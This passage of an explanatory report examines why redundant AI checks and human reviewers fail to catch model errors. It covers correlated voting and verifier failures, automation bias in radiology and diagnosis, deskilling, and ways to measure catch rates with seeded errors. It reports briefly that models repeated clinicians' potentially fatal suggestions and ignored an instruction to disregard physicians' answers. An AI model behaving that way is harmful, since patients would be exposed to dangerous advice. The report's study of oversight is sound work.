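With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the answers counted as wrong are matters of opinion.

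Legal questions gave a similar result. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models without internet access. The majority answer was right on 84.3 per cent of them, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but on average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

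Voting scored almost ten percentage points higher than the average model, which answered only about 75 per cent of the questions correctly, so Manrique and colleagues go too far when they conclude that voting does not help. The weakest models were right less than 60 per cent of the time, yet their votes counted as much as the best model's. A law firm that knows which model is best for its work would do better to use that one, but a firm that doesn't know could gain from a vote.

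Repeated checks have a similar limit. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) models a system that releases an answer only if every AI checker in a series accepts it. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and each checker accepts every correct answer and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. If the checkers' errors are independent, 99.9994 per cent of the answers that pass ten checks are correct. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the figure is 98.2 per cent. When errors are correlated, wrong answers that pass the early checks are more likely to pass later ones too, so each further check removes a smaller share of them. If there are some kinds of error that every checker always misses, adding more checks will not remove them.

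### Where voting works

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues used voting to complete a task of more than a million steps without an error. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs it takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave a language model the strategy and asked it for one move at a time. For each move, they collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. They discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these suggested the model was confused.

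Suppose the model gets each move right 99.8 per cent of the time. Without voting, it would make its first error after about 500 moves, on average. With a lead of three votes, and independent errors, the chance that a wrong move wins is about

(0.002 / 0.998)³ ≈ 8 in a billion

which adds up to less than 1 per cent over the whole puzzle. All the votes came from the same model, so this success did not depend on diversity. It depended on the steps being easy enough that the model was never usually wrong about any of them. Its errors were mostly random slips, and voting removes those very well. If a model usually misreads a certain kind of scan, asking it again will mostly confirm the misreading.

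A developer may also be able to divide tasks such as copying figures from a form, or applying a stated rule to each entry in a list, into small steps. But the puzzle's designers knew the right strategy in advance, while someone drafting a legal argument has to find one.

Using different models can also improve a vote if they are about equally accurate. Chen compared three answers from the best model with one answer from each of three models of similar accuracy. The mixed group scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average, though its 2-point gain on the mathematics problems could have been due to chance. When Chen combined models without matching their accuracy, the vote usually did worse than its best member, because weaker models outvoted it.

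### Different evidence

Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies when both versions come from the same pool, so that they find the same cases hard. Two methods with different weaknesses can do much better. In the earlier example, suppose that each channel still has trouble with a tenth of cases, but not the same tenth. The probability that both fail is then

0.8 × 0.001² + 0.2 × 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.00002

This is almost fifty times lower than when they share their hard cases, and even lower than if their failures were independent. Bishop describes two faults in reactor programs that behaved this way. One could produce only a wrong 1 and the other only a wrong 0, so they never gave the same wrong output.

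Channels are most likely to have different weaknesses if they use different evidence. If low sun blinds a car's camera, a second vision model will receive the same useless image, but radar can still measure the distance to the car in front. Ultrasound can show some tumours that dense breast tissue hides on a mammogram. A database of judgments can show that a case cited in a court brief does not exist, while a second language model may have learned the same false association as the first. Han recommends changing the model family, the type of input or the source of evidence instead of adding checks. Gorbett and colleagues' results suggest that changing only the model family helps least.

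Channels that use different evidence can still be built to the same mistaken requirement. In an experiment that Bishop reviews, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs to shut down a nuclear reactor. They worked carefully, and every remaining fault came from gaps or ambiguities in the specification. Bishop therefore suggests using protective systems that work in different ways. One might drop rods into the reactor core while another adds boron to the water, so that a mistake in the requirements for one need not affect the other.

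### A channel that may be perfect

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a way to combine two channels without assuming that their failures are independent. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012), they pair a complex channel with one so simple that it may have no faults. Engineers estimate p, how often the complex channel fails, and q, the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one case it could ever encounter.

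The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Whether a program contains a fault is settled before any particular case arrives, so it does not depend on how hard that case is. For given values of p and q, the two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

P(system fails on a case) ≤ p × q

If the complex channel fails on 1 case in 1,000 and engineers are 99 per cent sure that the simple one is perfect, the chance that the system fails on a given case is at most 1 in 100,000. The real figure may be lower, because the simple channel, even if imperfect, may not fail on the same cases as the complex one. Engineers could not multiply the two channels' failure rates in this way, because both might fail on the same hard cases.

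The argument supports pairing a large learned model with a short, verified program rather than with another large model. An engineer might be 99 per cent sure that a few hundred lines of code are perfect after proving them correct, but nobody could be that sure about a neural network that reads scans. A Simplex system with a verified monitor and brake follows the same principle.

However, p and q are only estimates, and the same misunderstanding could make both of them wrong. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a separate probability for shared mistakes. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both channels rest on the same wrong requirement and so fail together, the limit rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 11 in 100,000. The limit also holds only for dangers that the simple channel is built to handle.

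### When more protection makes a system less safe

Redundancy also adds parts that can fail. Knight and Leveson note that even in hardware, where the method began, these parts can make the system less reliable. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, develops this concern in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which examines proposals to protect nuclear sites with more guards.

An added safeguard can itself cause an accident. Engineers added a metal plate to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit as a safety measure. In 1966 it came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Adding guards can also create a risk, because one of them might help a thief. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to help, the chance that at least one is willing is about 1 per cent with ten guards and almost 10 per cent with a hundred.

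Sagan also expects backup to make people less careful. Each guard may be less watchful because others are on duty, and managers may take risks they would otherwise avoid. A hospital that adds a second model might give radiologists less time for each image. If the two models miss mostly the same tumours, patients could be worse off than with one model and a radiologist who had more time.

John Downer, who studies how regulators assess complex technology, makes the related argument in *When Failure Is an Option* (2009) that aircraft backups are rarely as separate as they look on paper, since a violent failure in one part can destroy others. In 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst in flight, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems. Each system was a backup for the others, but their lines ran close together in the tail. More than a hundred people died in the crash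 landing at Sioux City, Iowa.

Downer also points out that the mechanism that detects a failure and switches to the backup can fail too. Engineers can duplicate that mechanism, but then something has to manage the duplicates. A panel of language models has the same weakness, because it needs software to send out the question, compare the answers and count the votes. If that software cuts off the last page of a patient's notes, every model on the panel will work from the same incomplete record.

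For Downer, redundancy is also a way to calculate reliability that nobody could measure directly. Regulators can accept a claim of one failure in a billion hours because engineers multiply the failure rates of separate parts. This calculation is valid only if the parts fail independently. If they don't, adding a backup may lower the calculated risk much more than the real risk, and a regulator may approve a system it would have rejected without the backup.

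## Do human checkers catch the machine's errors?

A person who checks a model's output is also a second channel, and may be wrong on the same cases as the model. Unlike a second model, though, a human checker has usually seen the first answer before giving their own, and it can sway them. How well the arrangement works depends mostly on the catch rate, the share of the machine's errors that the checker detects and corrects. Checkers also make errors of their own when they reject correct outputs. If the model is wrong on a fraction e of cases, and the checker catches a fraction c of those errors but wrongly rejects a fraction r of the correct outputs, the final error rate is

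e(1 − c) + (1 − e)r

If the model is wrong on 5 per cent of cases, and the checker catches 80 per cent of its errors but rejects 1 per cent of its correct outputs, about 2 per cent of the final results will be wrong. Roughly half of those will be wrong because the checker rejected a correct output. Much of the evidence on real catch rates comes from medicine, where researchers can often establish the right answer and compare doctors' decisions with it.

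### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was the output of a new AI product. In fact, the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

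| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. The table compares readings made with correct and wrong suggestions, not readings made with and without AI, so the gap combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones.

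A smaller study, *Automation bias in action*, does compare readings with and without AI. Ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme assessed 60 cases on their own while a device tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they assessed the same cases with a real AI product. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed a cancer and left it unmarked, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. They also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

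An AI tool can cause radiologists to miss more of the tumours it doesn't mark and still help them find more cancers overall. Suppose that 1,000 women have cancer and the AI marks 900 of the tumours. If radiologists would have found 71 of the other 100 on their own but find only 39 with the AI, they miss 32 more cancers. They still find more overall if the marks help them find at least 33 more of the 900. The gain and the loss affect different patients, but the clinic's overall detection rate combines them, so it doesn't reveal the loss.

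Studies disagree about whether skill protects checkers from the machine's errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm on a scan, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 23 per cent of readings, compared with 63 per cent without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63 per cent of readings with or without AI. Each group contributed only 30 such readings. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) report in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* that an analysis of older detection software found the reverse. The software raised detection by 1.6 percentage points among the least skilled readers and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most skilled.

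### Doctors with AI training

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual references. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

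About 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians who did not know who had received the flawed advice scored the answers. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent and the group with flawed advice 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If these scores average all six cases, the difference on the three cases with flawed advice was probably larger.

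Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group that worked without AI. It does show that these physicians were vulnerable even after 20 hours of training. A later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way of prompting them to be more careful.

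Dratsch and Qazi both planted the errors, which let them control which advice was wrong but makes their results a poor guide to how often patients would be harmed. The advice was wrong in 30 per cent of Dratsch's test cases and 50 per cent of Qazi's, far more often than a hospital would accept, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Planted errors may also differ from a model's own. A model tends to fail on hard cases, which the checker might get wrong anyway, while a researcher can attach a wrong suggestion to an image that most radiologists would judge correctly. The eye-tracking study used the AI's real errors, but the researchers selected the 60 cases so that the AI was wrong on 28 of them.

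The high error rates don't necessarily exaggerate the effect of each error. Radiologists who often see bad suggestions may become suspicious, so a radiologist who sees one a month might follow it more readily than the participants did.

### Citations for a wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied errors that a model had made by itself. They built CORA, a system that searches skin-disease guidelines and a textbook and passes the relevant extracts to a language model. The model then answers the question and cites the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and decided whether to change their own answer.

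Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the question a second time.

In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong. When physicians judged that none of the citations supported CORA's answer, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92 per cent). When at least one citation seemed to support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23 (35 per cent). With so few cases, the true figures could be anywhere from 79 to 100 per cent for the first group and from 17 to 53 per cent for the second, but these ranges do not overlap. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the difference. Physicians who were unsure of an answer may have been more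 likely both to see support in a citation and to change their minds.

Physicians had some reason to rely on the citations. When most of the physicians who rated a question saw support in at least one citation, CORA was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent when they did not. Physicians who had been wrong were also more likely to adopt a correct answer when they saw support for it, with 77 per cent doing so, compared with 34 per cent without it. But a cited passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. A lawyer faces the same risk after checking only that a cited judgment exists and concerns the right area of law.

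The published counts also imply that the physicians caught about a third of CORA's errors. CORA was wrong in about 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians had been right in 48 of these on their own, but in only 31 after seeing CORA's answer. In 44 of the 61 errors they missed, their initial answer had also been wrong.

### Low rates of harm

Other studies report less harm. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The AI generally improved their performance. Wrong AI advice overturned correct assessments at a rate of about 7 per cent, similar to the 6 to 11 per cent in earlier medical studies.

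*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. A pathologist was right alone but wrong with the AI in only 32 of 5,264 paired readings, or 0.6 per cent. Accuracy rose from 83.2 to 91.7 per cent with the AI, and all eight pathologists improved.

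This is good evidence that the AI helped on balance, but not that the pathologists caught its errors, because there were very few to catch. The AI was wrong on just 15 cases, each read by eight pathologists, for a total of 120 readings. The pathologists gave the right diagnosis in 26 of these readings, a catch rate of 22 per cent, and the same wrong answer as the AI in 93. But in 81 of those 93 they had also been wrong without the AI, so its influence on them explains only a small part of the low catch rate. The same cases are often hard for both people and models, as they are for separately written programs.

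The pathologists lost more accuracy by rejecting the AI's correct diagnoses than by missing its errors. In roughly 350 readings, they gave a wrong diagnosis even though the AI's was right. By the formula above, missed AI errors added 1.8 percentage points to the final error rate, and rejected correct outputs added 6 to 7. On these cases, the AI alone was right 97.7 per cent of the time, more often than the pathologists were with its help. A hospital could not count on such accuracy for every task. When Guo and colleagues ran the model on new patients, it wrongly predicted spread to the lymph nodes in 95 of 300 patients who had none.

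### When radiologists overrule the software

Hospital records provide evidence from real errors rather than planted ones. In a study published in Radiology: Artificial Intelligence, researchers at Northwell Health, a US hospital group, examined 32,501 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs. AI software flagged suspected clots, and radiologists then read every scan. According to the trade publication RT, the radiologists and the AI agreed on 97.8 per cent of scans. When they disagreed, specialists reviewed the scan and found the radiologist had been right 88.7 per cent of the time. Radiologists found 483 clots that the software had missed, about 15 per cent of all confirmed cases.

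AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reports a lower figure, 77 per cent of 708 disagreements, from an earlier conference presentation of the same scans. On either figure, radiologists who overruled this software were usually right, and without the radiologists hundreds of patients with clots would have had a negative result.

These figures do not include a full catch rate, because the specialists reviewed only the disagreements. When a radiologist accepts a wrong "no clot" result, the case looks like a success because the radiologist and the AI agree. Measuring automation bias would require rereading a sample of the scans on which they agreed.

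At another site, the software was right in about 70 of its 95 disagreements with radiologists. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* compared an AI tool with radiologists' reports on 3,316 patients. The radiologists missed 60 clots, mostly in the smallest arteries, while the AI missed 23. The radiologists also raised more false alarms. A rule such as "when in doubt, trust the radiologist" would therefore have worked badly here, although it would have worked well in the previous hospital system.

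Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed such decisions over several years, across 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists in a hospital system that was introducing AI for the same condition. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots that the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected 12 per cent, and the rate then levelled off. The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them so carefully, and the rejection rate alone can't show which.

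Differences between colleagues persisted, with some radiologists rejecting half of the flags and others almost none. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot and the AI had not, the radiologist and AI readings agreed that there was no clot in 54 per cent of repeat scans done within 30 days. These scans do not show who was right, because treatment may have dissolved the clot by then and fewer than 4 per cent of patients had a repeat scan.

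### Wrong advice from people

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu respond to warnings about automation bias by arguing that wrong advice from people does similar harm. An experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which Roy and colleagues describe, supports them. Clinicians received advice written by people, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by a similar amount under either label. This suggests that part of what researchers call automation bias is a general readiness to accept advice when a case is uncertain, which would remain if a hospital replaced the software with a colleague's opinion.

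Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that checkers should aim for calibrated trust, relying on the AI where it is likely to be right and on their own judgement elsewhere. The lung-pathology results support this aim over general suspicion, because the pathologists would have lost even more accuracy by rejecting more of the advice. Chanda's physicians could tell right advice from wrong some of the time. They adopted 64 per cent of the correct answers that contradicted their own wrong ones, and resisted 65 per cent of the wrong answers that contradicted their own right ones. If they had simply deferred to CORA, they would have resisted almost none of those wrong answers.

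To calibrate their trust, checkers need some sign of which outputs are wrong. A doctor can learn that a particular colleague is weak on rare skin diseases, but a model's overall accuracy doesn't show which of its answers to doubt. In Chanda's study, citations, which were supposed to provide such a sign, misled physicians in some of the cases where the physicians most needed one.

### Why errors get past a checker

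Good models make errors rarely, and people are bad at spotting rare things. If a radiologist reads 50 scans a day and the model is wrong on 1 in 1,000, the radiologist meets an error about once every 20 working days. Tumours are also rare in screening. Only about 0.4 per cent of women in a screening programme have cancer, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, according to an editorial by visual search researcher Jeremy Wolfe, described in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). Paul Yi, a radiologist at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, says in Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* that finding the few wrong outputs among many correct ones requires "a whole mental rewiring".

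Romeo and Conti (2025) report in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, that reliability also increases trust. A better model can therefore improve safety by less than the drop in its error rate suggests. Suppose a model is wrong in 1 per cent of cases and a checker catches 80 per cent of the errors, so that errors get through in 0.2 per cent of cases. If the developers cut the model's error rate to 0.2 per cent and the checker then stops looking, as many errors get through as before.

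The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts a time limit on half of the images. Under the limit, the experts abandoned correct assessments because of wrong advice no more often, but their resulting estimates were further from the truth, and they gave the AI's estimate more weight. In the hospitals in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study, the number of these scans each radiologist read per month almost doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4, while patients' death rates stayed roughly the same. But radiologists read many other kinds of scan, so these figures are weak evidence of how rushed they were.

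Some outputs also take more effort to check than others, and Romeo and Conti report that people trust a system more readily when its output is harder to verify. A radiologist can check a box around a suspected tumour by looking inside it, but a written diagnosis is harder to check because the doctor may have to repeat most of the reasoning. Sánchez suggests that this difficulty could explain why access to GPT-4 barely helped physicians in a trial where 50 of them worked through difficult cases. Those with access scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, although GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial did not test this explanation, and physicians may also have asked the model poor questions or dismissed correct advice.

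Explanations can make an AI's wrong answers more convincing. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which heatmaps, which colour the part of an image that influenced the AI, made radiologists quicker to accept both correct and incorrect diagnoses. In another study, citations increased people's trust in a language model's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. Many people suspect that fluent, confident prose has a similar effect on doctors, but Sánchez found no study that had tested this directly.

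### Loss of skill

Checkers need to be able to do the task themselves, and using AI may give them less practice at it. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article for the World Economic Forum, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and may lose the ability to notice what a draft has left out. The article includes no measurements of this effect.

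The main direct evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks possible adenomas on the screen. The researchers studied 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

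The drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, as the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the researchers did not assign patients or periods at random. The patients examined without the software may have differed before and after its introduction, or detection may have been falling for some other reason. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they couldn't adjust for causes that nobody recorded. The study also can't show whether the doctors had lost skill or had just become less attentive when the software was off, or whether the effect would last beyond three months. Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 and found no other study that measured such a loss directly, so the result has yet to be replicated.

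In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, the software raised the share of examinations that detected an adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If the Polish result holds up, a clinic that adopts the software could find more adenomas while it is running, but fewer than it did before adoption whenever the software is unavailable.

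## How should human checking be arranged so that it works?

Suppose a hospital's model handles 10,000 cases and gets 1 per cent of them wrong, and the staff who check it catch 60 per cent of its errors. They miss 40 of the model's 100 errors. If they also wrongly overturn 0.5 per cent of the 9,900 correct outputs, they add about 50 errors of their own. The hospital ends up with about 90 wrong results, roughly 10 fewer than if nobody had checked. If the staff wrongly overturned about 0.6 per cent of the correct outputs, checking would not reduce the number of wrong results.

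Hospitals therefore need to count two kinds of correction. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls rejecting wrong advice a "corrective override" and rejecting right advice a "detrimental override". People can also lose some of what a model offers without rejecting its advice outright. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 250 physicians wrote treatment plans for difficult cases. The plans were scored out of 100 for how fully they met the requirements that senior specialists had set for each case. The physicians' plans scored 53 without AI and 66 with it, and the AI's own plans scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians it was helping. The scores don't measure benefit to patients, so the physicians may have had good reasons for some omissions.

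Checking also takes time, so an AI system saves labour only if checking its outputs and redoing the rejected ones takes less time than doing the work unaided. If a task takes ten minutes and staff redo 30 per cent of the outputs from scratch, each check must take less than seven minutes. Writers on legal practice call this the verification-value paradox. A slower check can still be worthwhile if the aim is fewer errors, but then the hospital should compare the results with those of its staff working alone.

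### Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer

In the mammography experiments, wrong suggestions swayed radiologists who saw them alongside the image. One possible remedy is to have checkers record their own judgement first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 that they had instructed to collaborate on diagnoses. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. One group could use the AI from the start. The other group first answered using conventional references, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and could revise those answers after reading its analysis.

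In the trial, physicians who saw the AI's analysis before giving their own scored 85 per cent. Those who gave their own first scored 75 per cent before seeing the AI's analysis and 82 per cent after. The three-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points or more. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

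This is evidence against judging first as a general way to improve accuracy, but we can learn little from it about catching errors. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone averaged 87 per cent, so following its advice was usually a good policy. The advice did mislead some physicians. In the group that judged first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the AI's advice and fell in 12.

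In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. On the findings that experts seldom dispute, when the AI was wrong, radiologists who judged before seeing its output were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for those who saw it immediately. When the AI was right, the figures were 94 and 96 per cent respectively.

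With so few participants, both differences could be due to chance. If they are real, judging first raises accuracy by four points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by two when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong on about 6 per cent of all findings. At that rate, judging first would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong output did at least about eight times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That may be true if accepting a wrong output means missing a cancer and rejecting a correct one means only a needless second look.

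The radiologists who judged first also made little use of the AI. After seeing its output, they changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5 per cent of those on which they had disagreed with it. A hospital that wants independent judgements needs a way to settle disagreements, such as a third reader, because the first reader will probably stand by the original answer. Judging first added little or no time, since both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds on each image.

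Having the human judge first can make the AI less independent too. In a sample of Everett and colleagues' cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the physician went first, but only 3 per cent of the time when the AI did. This happened even though the researchers had told the model to disregard the physician's answers.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how a clinician's errors affect models' answers, testing 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases. When the clinician's list omitted the true diagnosis, the models included it less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. Some models also repeated dangerous suggestions. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting,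 repeated 26 per cent of the next steps that expert raters thought could lead to a patient's death. To prevent this, the software can store the checker's judgement and withhold it from the model until the model has answered.

If people must record a full judgement before seeing the AI's, they do the whole task unaided and the AI saves them no labour. This suits a radiologist, who has to read the scan anyway, better than a lawyer who wants a first draft. An employer could instead require it for a random sample of cases and measure how often people change their answers after reading the AI's. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) suggests asking people to decide before seeing the AI's output in tasks without time pressure, partly to detect automation bias.

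### What the checker needs to see

One physician in Everett's trial noticed that the AI had described a patient as having a fever, although the case notes gave a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F. The physician pointed this out and the AI corrected itself. A physician who had received only the AI's summary could not have caught the error.

The checker therefore needs the original notes, image or judgment, preferably next to the claim that depends on it. An explanation from the model is a poor substitute, because the same model can produce a wrong answer and a plausible argument for it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes a tutoring task in which people with wrong AI suggestions made more wrong decisions than people with no suggestions. The result was the same whether the AI gave a label, wrote out its reasoning or highlighted parts of the text. The EDPS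 cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for fictional patients were less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

AI advice may be easier to check in some formats than in others. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists performed best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong advice. This may be because radiologists can compare each step with the image, whereas a list gives them little to compare.

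A checker's increased confidence does not show that any checking took place. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes trainee radiologists who reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. A common reason for changing a rating was that the AI had drawn attention to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

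### Signals about which outputs to doubt

A checker with limited time would do best to spend it on the outputs most likely to be wrong. In June 2026, Qazi and colleagues posted *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial that tested whether a warning signal could help checkers do this. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations.

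To set expectations, the researchers told a randomly chosen group of the physicians how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test. For each case, they also showed this group a numerical accuracy rating and a green, amber or red light, derived from the average rating of three language models from different families. Physicians given this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

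The gain covers all six cases, so it may combine better detection of the errors with better use of the correct advice. It is also impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the general accuracy figure and how much from the lights. More seriously, the lights may not work as well on a model's own errors. Researchers wrote the errors in this trial, and three other models may have had little trouble spotting them. But models tend to fail on the same hard cases, so the light may be green when ChatGPT makes an error. A hospital should test the lights on errors the model has made before it lets staff skim the green cases.

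Signals can also influence checkers more than they should, so a designer who turns a score into a coloured flag is making part of the checker's decision. In Fogliato's experiment, a red triangle appeared beside a finding when the AI's confidence reached 60 per cent. Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately reported 48 per cent of the findings just above that threshold but only 20 per cent of those just below it, although the AI's confidence was almost the same. Among those who had made their own judgement before seeing the output, the figures were 40 and 25 per cent.

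### Limits on caseload

How long a proper check takes depends on the task. The EDPS points out that confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes much less time than deciding whether the driver is breaking the law. No single caseload limit therefore suits every job, but an employer can work out a limit for each one. If a proper check takes four minutes and a checker has six hours a day for checking, the limit is 90 cases a day. If the employer assigns 180, the checker has an average of two minutes for each, even if the written procedure requires more.

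Employers are often tempted to exceed the limit, because they usually buy such systems to make decisions faster. Social media companies have given moderators only seconds to judge posts that software had flagged. In Poland, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined how much help they received. Job-centre advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so.

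The time a check takes in a trial may be a poor basis for the caseload limit, since people work differently when researchers are watching. A better method is to increase the caseload gradually and see when the catch rate starts to fall, which requires a way to measure that rate during ordinary work.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Airport screeners examine X-ray images of passengers' bags and have a few seconds to decide whether each bag needs a further search. Real bombs and guns are so rare that a screener could go years without learning whether they would notice one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. After the screener decides, the software shows whether they found the planted item.

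Planting threats makes targets more common, which counters the tendency to miss rare ones. In experiments reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, detection was lower when 2 per cent of images contained a target than when 50 per cent did. Planting threats also lets the airport measure screeners' performance. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport detected 88 per cent of the planted items. At many airports, EU rules require screeners whose performance falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

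A hospital or law firm could do the same by placing known wrong outputs (seeded errors) among the model's real outputs. Suppose it seeds 100 errors and its checkers catch 62. The true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 52 and 71 per cent. If the model itself makes 100 such errors in 10,000 cases, between 29 and 48 would probably get through. Narrowing the range to five percentage points either side of the estimate would take about 360 seeded errors.

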